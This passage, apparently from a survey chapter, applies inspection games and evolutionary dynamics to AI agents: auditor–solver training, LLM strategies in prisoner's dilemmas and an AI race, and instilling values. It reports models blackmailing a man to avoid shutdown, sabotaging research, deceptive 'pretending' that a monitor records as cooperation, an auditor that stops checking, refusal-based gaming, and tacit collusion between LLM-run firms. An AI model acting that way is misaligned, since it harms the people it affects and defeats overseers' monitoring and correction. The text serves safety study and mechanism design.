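Agarwal and colleagues do not present the formula as new. Economists had long studied such *inspection games*, and Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, analysed one between drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. He accuses Becker and others of a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is to treat a thinking opponent like the weather. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of meeting a patrol depends on how many people speed. In his game, police respond to a higher fine by patrolling less, and the rate of speeding stays the same. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect. A boss who can set the punishments should therefore raise them to save on supervision, not to improve behaviour. Anyone who wants fewer violations has to change the payoffs of the police.

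Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that found no firm proof that penalties deter crime. This is weak evidence because, as he notes, the law may become stricter when crime rises, which could hide a real deterrent effect.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, reply that the result disappears if the enforcer moves first. The police would announce how often they will patrol and stick to it, even when there is nobody left to catch. Suppose the auditor in the example above must check 26% of answers whatever happens. The solver now loses 0.04 points on average by misbehaving, so it always behaves. With a gap of 8, checking 13% would be enough, so Becker's trade-off between detection and severity applies again. But an auditor that finds only good answers loses 4 points per check, or about 1 point per answer at the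 26% rate, whereas it would break even if it could choose how often to check. Somebody else has to cover that loss and make sure the auditor keeps checking.

An AI developer can do this more easily than a police chief, because software can keep selecting answers for random checks even when the checks rarely find anything. Agarwal and colleagues sketch a scheme in which an auditor flags answers that look wrong, and a judge reviews all of those plus a random share of the rest. Neither agent can predict the random picks. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both agents can lose points, so the auditor can't hide errors by keeping quiet. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to a 2012 proposal by the economist David Rahman to keep monitors honest by occasionally planting violations for them to find. However, the developer still has to pay for the random reviews and commit to keeping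 them, even after a year in which they find nothing.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also object that real choices are rarely all or nothing. If people can choose how much to offend and the police can choose how hard to work, penalties matter even when nobody moves first. If the choices are discrete, the paradox holds only for small changes in the penalty. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, responded with two more models, one in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs and one with many possible actions, and got his original result in both.

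Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, shows how both sides can be right. In his model, a firm chooses among several levels of spending on something like pollution control, and an agency decides how often to inspect. Suppose that a factory saves 10 by dumping all its waste and 5 by dumping half. The fines are 20 and 15. An inspection costs the agency 2, and it values catching a full dumper at 10 and a half dumper at 4. Franckx's formulas then give the following:

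| Fine for dumping everything | What the factory does | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Dumps everything 20% of the time | 50% |
| 25 | Dumps everything 20% of the time | 40% |
| 40 | Dumps half its waste 50% of the time | 33% |

Raising the fine from 20 to 25 changes only the agency's inspections, as Tsebelis says. Raising it to 40 does change the factory's behaviour, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen say, but average dumping rises from 20% of the waste to 25%. The factory switches from the worst offence to a milder one, which it can commit more often because the agency gains less from catching it.

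People in laboratories do not follow either theory exactly. According to Agarwal and colleagues, experiments find that inspectors do check less when punishments rise, but that offenders also offend less, which the mixed equilibrium does not predict. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, explain that people don't think far enough ahead for the paradox to apply in full. Changing the monitor's payoffs is not certain to reduce misbehaviour. Adamson and Rentschler (2025), in *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, varied how much an officer in an experiment lost for punishing the innocent. In the solver–auditor formula, a larger loss from false positives means more misbehaviour. In their more complex game, where the officer splits a budget between patrols and investigations, a larger loss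 led the officer to punish fewer innocent people but did not change the amount of crime.

The equilibrium is therefore a doubtful forecast of what two language models will do, but it does identify the danger that an auditor will stop auditing.

### Why the rewards should keep changing

Tsebelis thought that trial and error would bring both sides to the mixed equilibrium. Later work on learning in games, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, shows that learners can also circle around it without settling. A language model in training changes a little at a time. While auditing is above 25%, the solver slowly comes to behave more often. Once it behaves more than two thirds of the time, auditing slowly declines. When auditing falls below 25%, the solver starts to behave less often again.

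In the mixed equilibrium, a third of the answers are bad, so a designer would prefer that the solver behave and the auditor rarely need to check. No fixed rewards make that outcome an equilibrium as long as misbehaving is tempting. But because the agents change their strategies slowly, a designer might be able to keep them near it by continually adjusting the rewards.

The penalties in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment change the agents themselves through training. The researchers do not assume that a model thinks about its rewards.

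Nobody can work out in advance which rewards will produce which behaviour, so the researchers treat the choice as a *bandit problem*. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Here the machines are eight *reward profiles*, each listing what every agent gains or loses in each outcome. For example, one rewards the solver more for admitting that it can't answer, and another penalises the auditor more for missed errors.

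Each round goes as follows:

1. A controller picks one of the eight profiles.
2. The solver trains under that profile for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed. Then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
3. Both agents work on problems kept out of the training set, and the controller scores the results by the designer's own values.
4. The controller updates its running average for the profile, giving old scores less weight because the agents have changed since.

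The controller picks the next profile by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random number for each profile, centred on the profile's average score, and picks the profile with the highest draw. The draws vary more for profiles it has tried less in recent rounds, so it still tries them occasionally.

The designer's values are separate from the rewards. The values define how good each outcome is, and the rewards are only a means of producing better outcomes.

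| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Right answer, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, not caught | −1.0 |

### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems, with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights. The solver either writes a Python program or declines. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then either writes one test it expects the program to fail or declines. The researchers run the benchmark's own tests to check which was right. They count every wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination.

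They trained for 80 rounds and compared the changing rewards with three alternatives that used the same number of training steps. *Solver-only* trained the solver without an auditor and gave it 1 point for a correct program and 0 otherwise. *Fixed-binary* trained both agents on rewards of 0 or 1. *Fixed-default* kept one of the eight profiles throughout.

| Method | Wrong programs, share of all attempts and refusals |
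|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver-only | 62.2% |
| Fixed-binary | 60.8% |
| Fixed-default | 59.8% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |

The paper reports the drop from 59.8% to 28.6% as a 52% reduction. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of recent contest problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the fixed-binary solver, a 32% reduction. Each method had only one training run, so luck could explain some of the difference, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide on the held-out problems.

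Most of the improvement, on LiveCodeBench at least, comes from declining the right problems. When the researchers blocked the trained solver from declining, it failed 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems, about the same as the model before training, and 99% of those it would have declined. This helps anyone who would rather have no program than a broken one. But the solver also got fewer problems right overall than fixed-binary did, and scored worse on the designer's values than even the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to a balance between trying and declining that did not suit the new, harder problems. The table of values must also be partly responsible, because it gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for an honest refusal.

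The fixed-default run failed in the way the theory describes. By round 46 the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time. It lost no points for declining, even when the program was wrong, but could lose 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for a malformed test. The solver earned 0.1 for a wrong program that nobody caught, the same as for declining, so it had no reason to decline when the auditor so rarely wrote tests.

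Agarwal and colleagues explain that the auditor stopped checking because correct programs had become common. That can only be part of the explanation, since about 60% of the programs on held-out problems were still wrong. Under the theory, the auditor should have resumed checking. It likely didn't partly because of the training method, which generates eight responses to the same program and reinforces the better ones. If all eight are refusals, there is nothing to compare, and the auditor stops learning. A trained monitor can remain idle long after checking has become worthwhile again.

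It is less clear that the bandit search caused the success. Over 80 rounds, the controller came close to taking turns among the profiles, using each one between 8 and 11 times. Its final estimates of their values were also almost equal, from 0.260 to 0.278. The benefit may have come from variety, which kept either agent from settling into a bad habit, rather than from finding the best rewards. Comparison with a controller that picks profiles at random would settle the question, but the baselines did not include one. The researchers did find that switching too often hurts, since 160 short rounds worked worse than 80, while 40 long ones worked better.

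They also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. The final solver scored 0.18 even with the untrained auditor and 0.21 with the final one, while the untrained solver scored only 0.09 with the final auditor. Monitoring had therefore raised the score mainly by changing the solver. The final solver also kept declining hard problems on LiveCodeBench, where no reward depended on it.

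Rewarding refusals directly seems much simpler than using an auditor, but it made the solver refuse almost everything. In this test, a solver without an auditor received 0.1 points for declining, so declining earned more on average than attempting any problem it had less than a 10% chance of solving. The solver declined 97.5% of the held-out problems and all 400 on LiveCodeBench. Its hallucination rate there was zero, which made it the best solver by the paper's headline measure even though it solved none of the problems. With an auditor and changing rewards, the solver learned to decline some problems while still attempting the rest.

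### Answers that nobody can check

Programs are unusually easy to check, because one can run them. For most other work the final check is itself a judgement that may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to a judge that makes mistakes. If the solver always does what it intends, the deterrence margin becomes

audit rate × (share of bad answers condemned − share of good answers condemned) × gap − gain

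Suppose the judge marks 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones as bad. The difference is 0.6, so with the original gap of 4, the auditor has to send 42% of answers to the judge, instead of 25%, to deter the solver. If the judge marks 60% of bad answers and 50% of good ones as bad, the difference is only 0.1, and even checking every answer deters the solver only if the gap exceeds 10.

A fallible judge can also keep the auditor auditing. It marks some good answers as bad, so the auditor still earns rewards when the solver never misbehaves. With the 80/20 judge, a catch reward above 18 makes constant auditing and constant good behaviour an equilibrium, in which all of the auditor's rewards come from good answers wrongly marked as bad.

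A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones condemns both equally often. The first term of the margin is then zero, so no audit rate or penalty can deter anything. This is the formal version of an objection a reader raised when Elad Hazan, one of the paper's four authors, presented the work online. The reader argued that, given a trustworthy way to settle disputes, many existing methods already work and nobody needs to think about a model's character. The hard problem is to get good behaviour where nobody can check it. That depends entirely on how the model generalises from the cases people could check, which is close to what "moral character" means.

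Hazan had answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that alignment is a broader problem than judging an individual's character. In his view, social pressure and evolution produce moral character, and he asked whether shaping it explicitly is the only way to proceed. He has a fair point that incentives may well produce character, and the solver that kept declining hard problems after its training ended is a small example. But a designer still can't tell from this whether the character produced by a given set of audits will hold up in situations the audits can't cover. The paper acknowledges that its method "does not solve the problem of obtaining reliable supervision".

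## How imitation and selection spread a strategy

Agarwal and colleagues' solver learned to decline hard problems through training. A population of agents can also change through selection, as when operators copy their best-scoring agents, or through imitation, when agents adopt strategies that worked for others. Either way, strategies that score higher become more common.

### The replicator equation

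Suppose a large population plays the original prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and defecting carries an expected penalty *f*. Let *x* be the share of agents that cooperate. A cooperator gets 2 points when it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2*x*. A defector gets 3 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, minus the penalty, so it averages 1 + 2*x* − *f*. Cooperators therefore earn *f* − 1 more than defectors for any *x*.

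Now suppose that agents occasionally compare scores with a random peer. If the peer is doing better, the agent switches to the peer's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Nothing changes unless a cooperator meets a defector, and the chance of that is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). In suitable units of time, this gives

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f* − 1)

The share of cooperators shrinks towards zero when the penalty *f* is 0.5 and grows towards 100% when it is 1.5. The change happens at *f* = 1, which is also where cooperation becomes strictly dominant, so in this game agents that blindly copy others end up with the same strategy as agents that carefully calculate their best choice.

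At *f* = 1.5, cooperators take longer to grow from 1% of the population to 10% than from 10% to 50%, because at first there are few of them to copy. A penalty that will eventually work can therefore seem to be failing for quite a while.

With more than two strategies, the same idea gives the general *replicator equation*:

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × (average payoff of strategy *i* − average payoff of the whole population)

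### Why the starting point can matter

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if rare alternatives cannot displace it once nearly everyone uses it. An alternative must earn less against the common strategy than the common strategy earns against itself. If the two earn the same, the common strategy must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. In the game above, defection is evolutionarily stable when the penalty is below 1, and cooperation is evolutionarily stable when the penalty is above 1.

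Universal cooperation and universal defection can both be stable, in which case the starting share of cooperators decides which one the population reaches. In the earlier variant where mutual defection pays 1.5 each and the expected penalty is 1.2, the share of cooperators, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(0.5*x* − 0.3). This rate is positive only when *x* is above 60%, so a population that starts with 61% cooperators ends up cooperating universally, while one that starts with 59% ends up defecting universally.

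A designer can use a temporary change in incentives to permanently change which strategy is most common. A penalty of 1.6 makes the share of cooperators grow from any starting point above zero. Once it passes 60%, the designer can lower the penalty to 1.2 and cooperation will keep spreading. Repeated play also has a threshold. When the chance of another round is 0.8, grim trigger spreads against permanent defection only if more than 25% of the population already uses it.

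### Small populations

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. In a group of a dozen agents, a good strategy may die out by accident. Many models therefore use a copying rule in which an agent adopts a peer's strategy with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βg*)), where *g* is how much more the peer earns and *β* is the *strength of selection*. If the peer earns 0.5 points more, the probability is 99% when *β* is 10. When selection is weak, with *β* at 0.1, the probability is 51%, which is close to a coin toss.

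Small groups also differ from large ones, apart from any effect of luck, because an agent that cooperates in a small group noticeably raises its rivals' scores. This matters because selection favours agents that outscore their rivals. Suppose six cooperators and six defectors all play one another, with an expected penalty of 1.1. Cooperation is strictly dominant, so every defector would score more if it switched. But each cooperator meets five cooperators and six defectors and averages 0.91 points, while each defector meets six cooperators and five defectors and averages 0.99, so defection tends to spread. Cooperators outscore defectors only if the penalty exceeds about 1.18.

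### A race in which one number changes the prevalent strategy

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an evolutionary model of a race between two AI companies. In every round, each company chooses to work safely and advance 1 step, or unsafely and advance 1.5. Unsafe work also earns more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20% chance of being the last.

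The company in front wins 100 points, and companies that tie share them. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner worked unsafely. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds and has no risk of a setback.

The model has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening safely and the other unsafely. The table gives average payoffs, calculated from the rules of the game, against a rival that opens safely and then copies. Always working safely earns 59, the same as the last strategy in the table. The final column gives the most common strategy in the evolutionary model.

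| Maximum risk | Always unsafe | Open unsafely, then copy | Open safely, then copy | Prevalent strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 107 | 87 | 59 | Always unsafe |
| 0.60 | 47 | 62 | 59 | Open unsafely, then copy |
| 0.90 | 12 | 47 | 59 | Open safely, then copy |

Changing the risk alone changes the prevalent strategy twice, but it does not always change what the companies do. The model predicts 99.2% unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98.0% at the middle one and 1.9% at the highest. At a risk of 0.60, a company that opens unsafely gains an advantage over a rival that opens safely, because the two then take turns working unsafely and the unsafe opener is half a step ahead after every odd round. Once unsafe openers are common, though, they mostly meet each other. Each copies the other's unsafe first move and neither ever stops working unsafely, so they average 27 points instead of 59.

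Pham and colleagues then had language models play the race against copies of themselves. The table shows the share of unsafe choices for five of the models, from ten races at each level of risk.

| | Risk 0.10 | Risk 0.60 | Risk 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
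| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

None of the five models made the predicted switch. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but not nearly careful enough, and the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested separately, came closest to a sharp switch. It played unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33% unsafe play over the first five rounds suggests it also played safely at a risk of 0.60, where the evolutionary model predicts a ruinous race.

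The evolutionary model is meant to describe which strategies survive a long period of copying, not to forecast how a particular language model plays. The language models had not been through such a period. Some of them may also have misunderstood the game. In a comprehension test, a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

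The wording of the prompt affected the GPT models' play more than the danger did. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 percentage points for GPT-5 nano and by 98 for GPT-5.4 nano. To get safer play from these two models, an operator would have done better to edit the instructions than to increase the loss from an accident.

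### Larger stakes

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change any agent's best move. In the replicator equation, it makes the population follow the same path ten times faster. But in a small population, it has the same effect as multiplying the strength of selection by ten, so it can change which strategies are common.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The players knew the game would last ten rounds. In the evolutionary model, chance kept several strategies common when stakes were small, but permanent defection took over almost completely when stakes were large.

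Five language models moved the other way on average. Once the multiplier reached 0.25, 26–31% of their play resembled permanent defection, compared with 45–100% in the evolutionary model. Most of this shift came from GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. Grok cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, depending on the multiplier, and mostly defected at the smallest stakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen model changed by less than 10 percentage points.

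The two results are compatible. In the evolutionary model, larger stakes make successful strategies spread more reliably. In the experiment, no strategy spread, and each model responded to different numbers in its prompt. Han and colleagues could not identify why the numbers mattered. Most of the change occurred at multipliers of 1 or below, so the models may handle fractions badly. The prompt also kept the same story about a criminal interrogation while the penalties grew.

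At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated *more* when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative", so it would be a mistake to treat their behaviour there as a considered response to incentives. The practical lesson for designers is to test a fine at the size agents will face, since a result in units of 0.1 may not hold in units of 100.

### When aggressive and deceptive strategies persist

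Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied selection among language-model strategies directly in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. For each combination of model and prompt style, they requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which they turned into programs. In each round, players earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5.

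The researchers then simulated populations of 12 agents, each aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Every agent played every other, drawing a program of its own type for each match. The researchers then copied one agent, picked with probability proportional to its score, over another picked at random, and repeated this until only one type was left. If scores made no difference, each type's chance of taking over would equal its initial share, which gives a baseline for judging whether selection favours it.

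When the population started with four agents of each type, aggressive agents took over in only 4–19% of runs without noise, below the 33% baseline. When it started with eight aggressive agents, they took over in 35–66% of runs, against a baseline of 67%. The highest figure came from ChatGPT-4o with the simplest prompt. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against each other, while its cooperative and neutral ones earned only 1.55 against them, so aggression was evolutionarily stable. In the starting population, all three types averaged 1.94 points, so selection initially favored none of them and the outcome was close to the baseline.

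Aggressive agents also did better when each move had a 10% chance of coming out wrong. Willis and colleagues suggest that such noise hides aggression, because victims hesitate to retaliate against a defection that might be an accident. Luck may also explain part of the effect. Noise narrowed the payoff gaps between the types, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it moved the aggressive takeover rate closer to the baseline, as expected if chance mattered more.

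That explanation does not cover every case. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. When populations started balanced and there was no noise, cooperative agents won most often in ten of twelve cases, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. But with noise and an aggressive majority, aggressive strategies generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in up to 77% of runs, too far above the 67% baseline to be explained by chance.

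In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code before playing. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. When they put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, deception persisted in one game and died out in another.

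In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable, so the initial mix decided which prevailed. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take the other player's coins, making that player lose 2 points, plain payoff maximisers displaced both cooperators and deceivers. Writing a program that cooperates is harder in the Coin Game because the program has to handle positions and movement as well as the opponent's past choices. These results come from only one model and ten runs per pairing, so they are best read as examples of what selection can do.

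### Copying what seems to work

Agents that imitate successful peers can copy only the successes they observe. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents that share a stock of fish. An agent that takes too many fish looks successful until the stock collapses, while one that takes too few starves. The agents can see how well some of their peers are doing, and they can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another.

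The stock replaces itself fastest when it is half full. At a growth rate of 0.2, the agents can then take 5% of the lake's capacity each round without depleting it, and at 0.6 they can take 15%. In simulations with simple rule-following agents, heavier punishment generally helped the group survive when the growth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75, though the effect was not linear. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the stock declined faster.

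The experiments with language models gave them an altruistic or selfish starting outlook and varied the resource's growth rate, but did not include this comparison of punishments. At a growth rate of 0.2, groups of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started out altruistic. At 0.6, where the resource could support heavier use, smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes fished too little and starved.

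Imitation alone barely helped groups last longer. In tests with three of the models, groups that could neither imitate nor agree on a rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and groups that could only imitate lasted 17.6. Groups that could only vote on a shared rule lasted 27.1, and 38.2 if they started out selfish. Gupta and colleagues suggest that imitators copied whoever had recently caught the most, which is a poor guide to how much fishing the lake can sustain.

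Agents can also pass on methods that their designers never wanted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an unsanctioned message board helped rule-breaking spread among OpenAI's agents under evaluation.

### Does competition select for selfish AI?

According to a 2023 argument, competition will favour selfish AI agents, whatever most developers intend. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the competitor's agent has all the same options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more. Other companies then copy it or lose business. For the same reason, they remove human checks that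 slow their agents down.

The argument assumes that agents differ, that companies copy the successful ones, that selfishness brings success, and that nobody manages to restrain the competition. The first two assumptions are plausible. The third depends on the game. In the simulations above, aggressive strategies usually lost to cooperative ones when they started on equal terms. The argument also includes the caveat that better-designed motives, constraints and institutions might counteract the pressure toward selfishness.

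Developers decide which models to release and buyers decide which to use, and both can change their criteria, whereas nobody sets the payoffs in nature. If buyers reject agents that break rules, rule-breaking carries a penalty, and the sign of *f* − 1 can change. Self-interest alone may be enough to make buyers avoid aggressive agents. With two of the three prompt styles, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies did worse than its other strategies against every type of opponent, so users would have no reason to choose them, as Willis and colleagues point out.

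This reply is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A buyer may be happy with an agent that cheats others on the buyer's behalf, and a developer that refuses to sell such agents may lose customers to one that sells them. Somebody then has to impose the criteria on all competing developers.

They also have to be able to recognise the agents they want. Pretending, for example, has the effects of defection, but the monitor records it as cooperation. With an expected penalty of 1.5 on open defection, cooperators earn 0.5 points more than open defectors, and pretenders earn 1 point more than cooperators. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of pretenders to cooperators therefore has twice the growth rate of the ratio of cooperators to open defectors. The penalty would still appear to be working, because the monitor would record fewer and fewer defections.

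## Instilled values compared with enforced incentives

A heavier fine does not deter agents that pretend to cooperate, because the monitor never catches them. A developer can instead try to build agents that would cooperate even if nobody was monitoring them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written what it calls a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have, and trains its models to act accordingly.

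### Training a model to resist temptation

One way to test how well this works is to put a model in a situation that tempts it to misbehave, before and after the training, and count how often it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports tests of this kind on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, the model handles email for an organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. Models that blackmail him often reason that they can't pursue their goal once they are shut down. In two other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

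Training doesn't change the scenarios themselves. Kyle still plans the shutdown and blackmail might still stop him, so any change in behaviour has to come from the model.

Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI turned down the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new refusals under extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules while arguing against unjust ones. These refusals explained why the tempting option was wrong. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. Training on the new refusals lowered the rate to 3%.

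| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that give ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks the model what to do. The model faces no temptation and takes no action, but it learned as much from this data as from 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer using the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

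The advice result is also better evidence of a change in values, because a model can learn to pass a test without changing much else. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

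The researchers also wrote documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it, and trained a model on these before teaching it to chat. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was designed to address blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training never covered, a model draws on the text about AI characters it was trained on, much of it science fiction. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training was chat, whereas the tests let the model act on its own with tools. In line with this explanation, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

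If that is right, training partly attaches good values to a character that the model can stop playing. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models would do harm in other situations, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

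### Writing the values as a formula

A constitution is long, and its effect on a particular choice is hard to predict, but economists can write simpler values as exact formulas. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to follow one of two such formulas. The selfish agent counts only the points it expects to get. The moral agent also counts the points it would get if the other player acted exactly as it does, and weights the two numbers equally. The second number comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow.

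The prisoner's dilemma from the start shows how this works. Let *k* be the weight on the Kantian number, and suppose the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Its two options are then worth:

cooperate: (1 − *k*) × 2*p* + *k* × 2

defect: (1 − *k*) × (1 + 2*p*) + *k* × 1

Cooperating is worth 2*k* − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates if *k* is above one half, whatever it expects the other to do. An agent that cares about the other player's points has the same threshold in this game, but for a different reason, since the Kantian agent puts no value on those points. Lu and colleagues explain that in games where one player can invest money with another, a strong altruist always invests, whereas a Kantian keeps the money if universal investing would leave people worse off.

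The researchers worked out the best choice under each formula in a series of prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o on those choices together with step-by-step reasoning. This small dataset was enough to produce two agents that behaved differently, including in games outside the training set. When the researchers only described the same preferences in the prompt, GPT-4o cooperated a great deal whether the prompt called it self-interested or moral, and it did not adjust to the payoffs as either description implied.

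### Fines against a written rule

An experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, which tests their own proposal for governing groups of agents, comes closest to comparing incentives and values directly. Two language models each run a firm in a *Cournot market*, where the price of a product falls as more units of it are on sale. Both firms can make two products, A and B, up to 100 units in total per round. Firm 1 makes A more cheaply, at $40 a unit instead of $50, and firm 2 makes B more cheaply.

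The firms can collude without exchanging a word, by each staying out of the other's market. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one replicates, a product's price starts at $100 and drops by 50 cents for each unit on sale. A firm that makes only its cheaper product, and has that market to itself, does best by making 60 units. It sells them at $70 and earns $1,800. It could earn another $200 by also making 20 units of the other product, but that would cost its rival $600. If the firms have only these two options, their profits are:

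| | Firm 2 divides the market | Firm 2 competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 divides the market** | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,200, 2,000 |
| **Firm 1 competes** | 2,000, 1,200 | 1,400, 1,400 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which customers want the firms to defect, because competition lowers the price from $70 to $60. In a single round, competing is strictly dominant. But the firms meet repeatedly, and a firm that gains $200 today by competing may lose $400 in every later round. Grim trigger can sustain collusion as long as there is at least a one in three chance of another round.

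Pierucci and colleagues compared three regimes. In all of them, the prompt told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit.

- In the *ungoverned* regime, nothing restrained the firms.
- In the *constitutional* regime, a notice in the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. (This has nothing to do with the way Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution.)
- In the *institutional* regime, a program watched the quantities for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or specialising too much. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally shut it out of the market for a few rounds. A firm that changed its ways could return to good standing.

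As in Becker's model, the expected sanction has to match the gain from the offence, which is $400 a round in the simplified market above. The smallest fine takes $630 of a colluding firm's profit, so it would have to apply in 63% of the rounds in which the firm colludes. The largest takes all $1,800, so 22% would be enough.

To measure collusion, the researchers calculated the market's equilibrium and compared each firm's specialisation and the concentration of each product's supply with their equilibrium levels. A run fell into tier 0 if neither measure exceeded its equilibrium level. A run fell into tier 4, "severe", if a firm's specialisation exceeded that level by more than 150%, if supply concentration exceeded it by more than 80%, or if both passed somewhat lower thresholds. Complete division of the market, as in the example above, is well inside tier 4.

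Each regime had 90 runs, split evenly among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings matched a model with itself and three mixed two models.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

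The institution lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Under it, the mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 when two copies of Grok played each other but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when two copies of GPT-5 Mini did.

### What the market experiment leaves open

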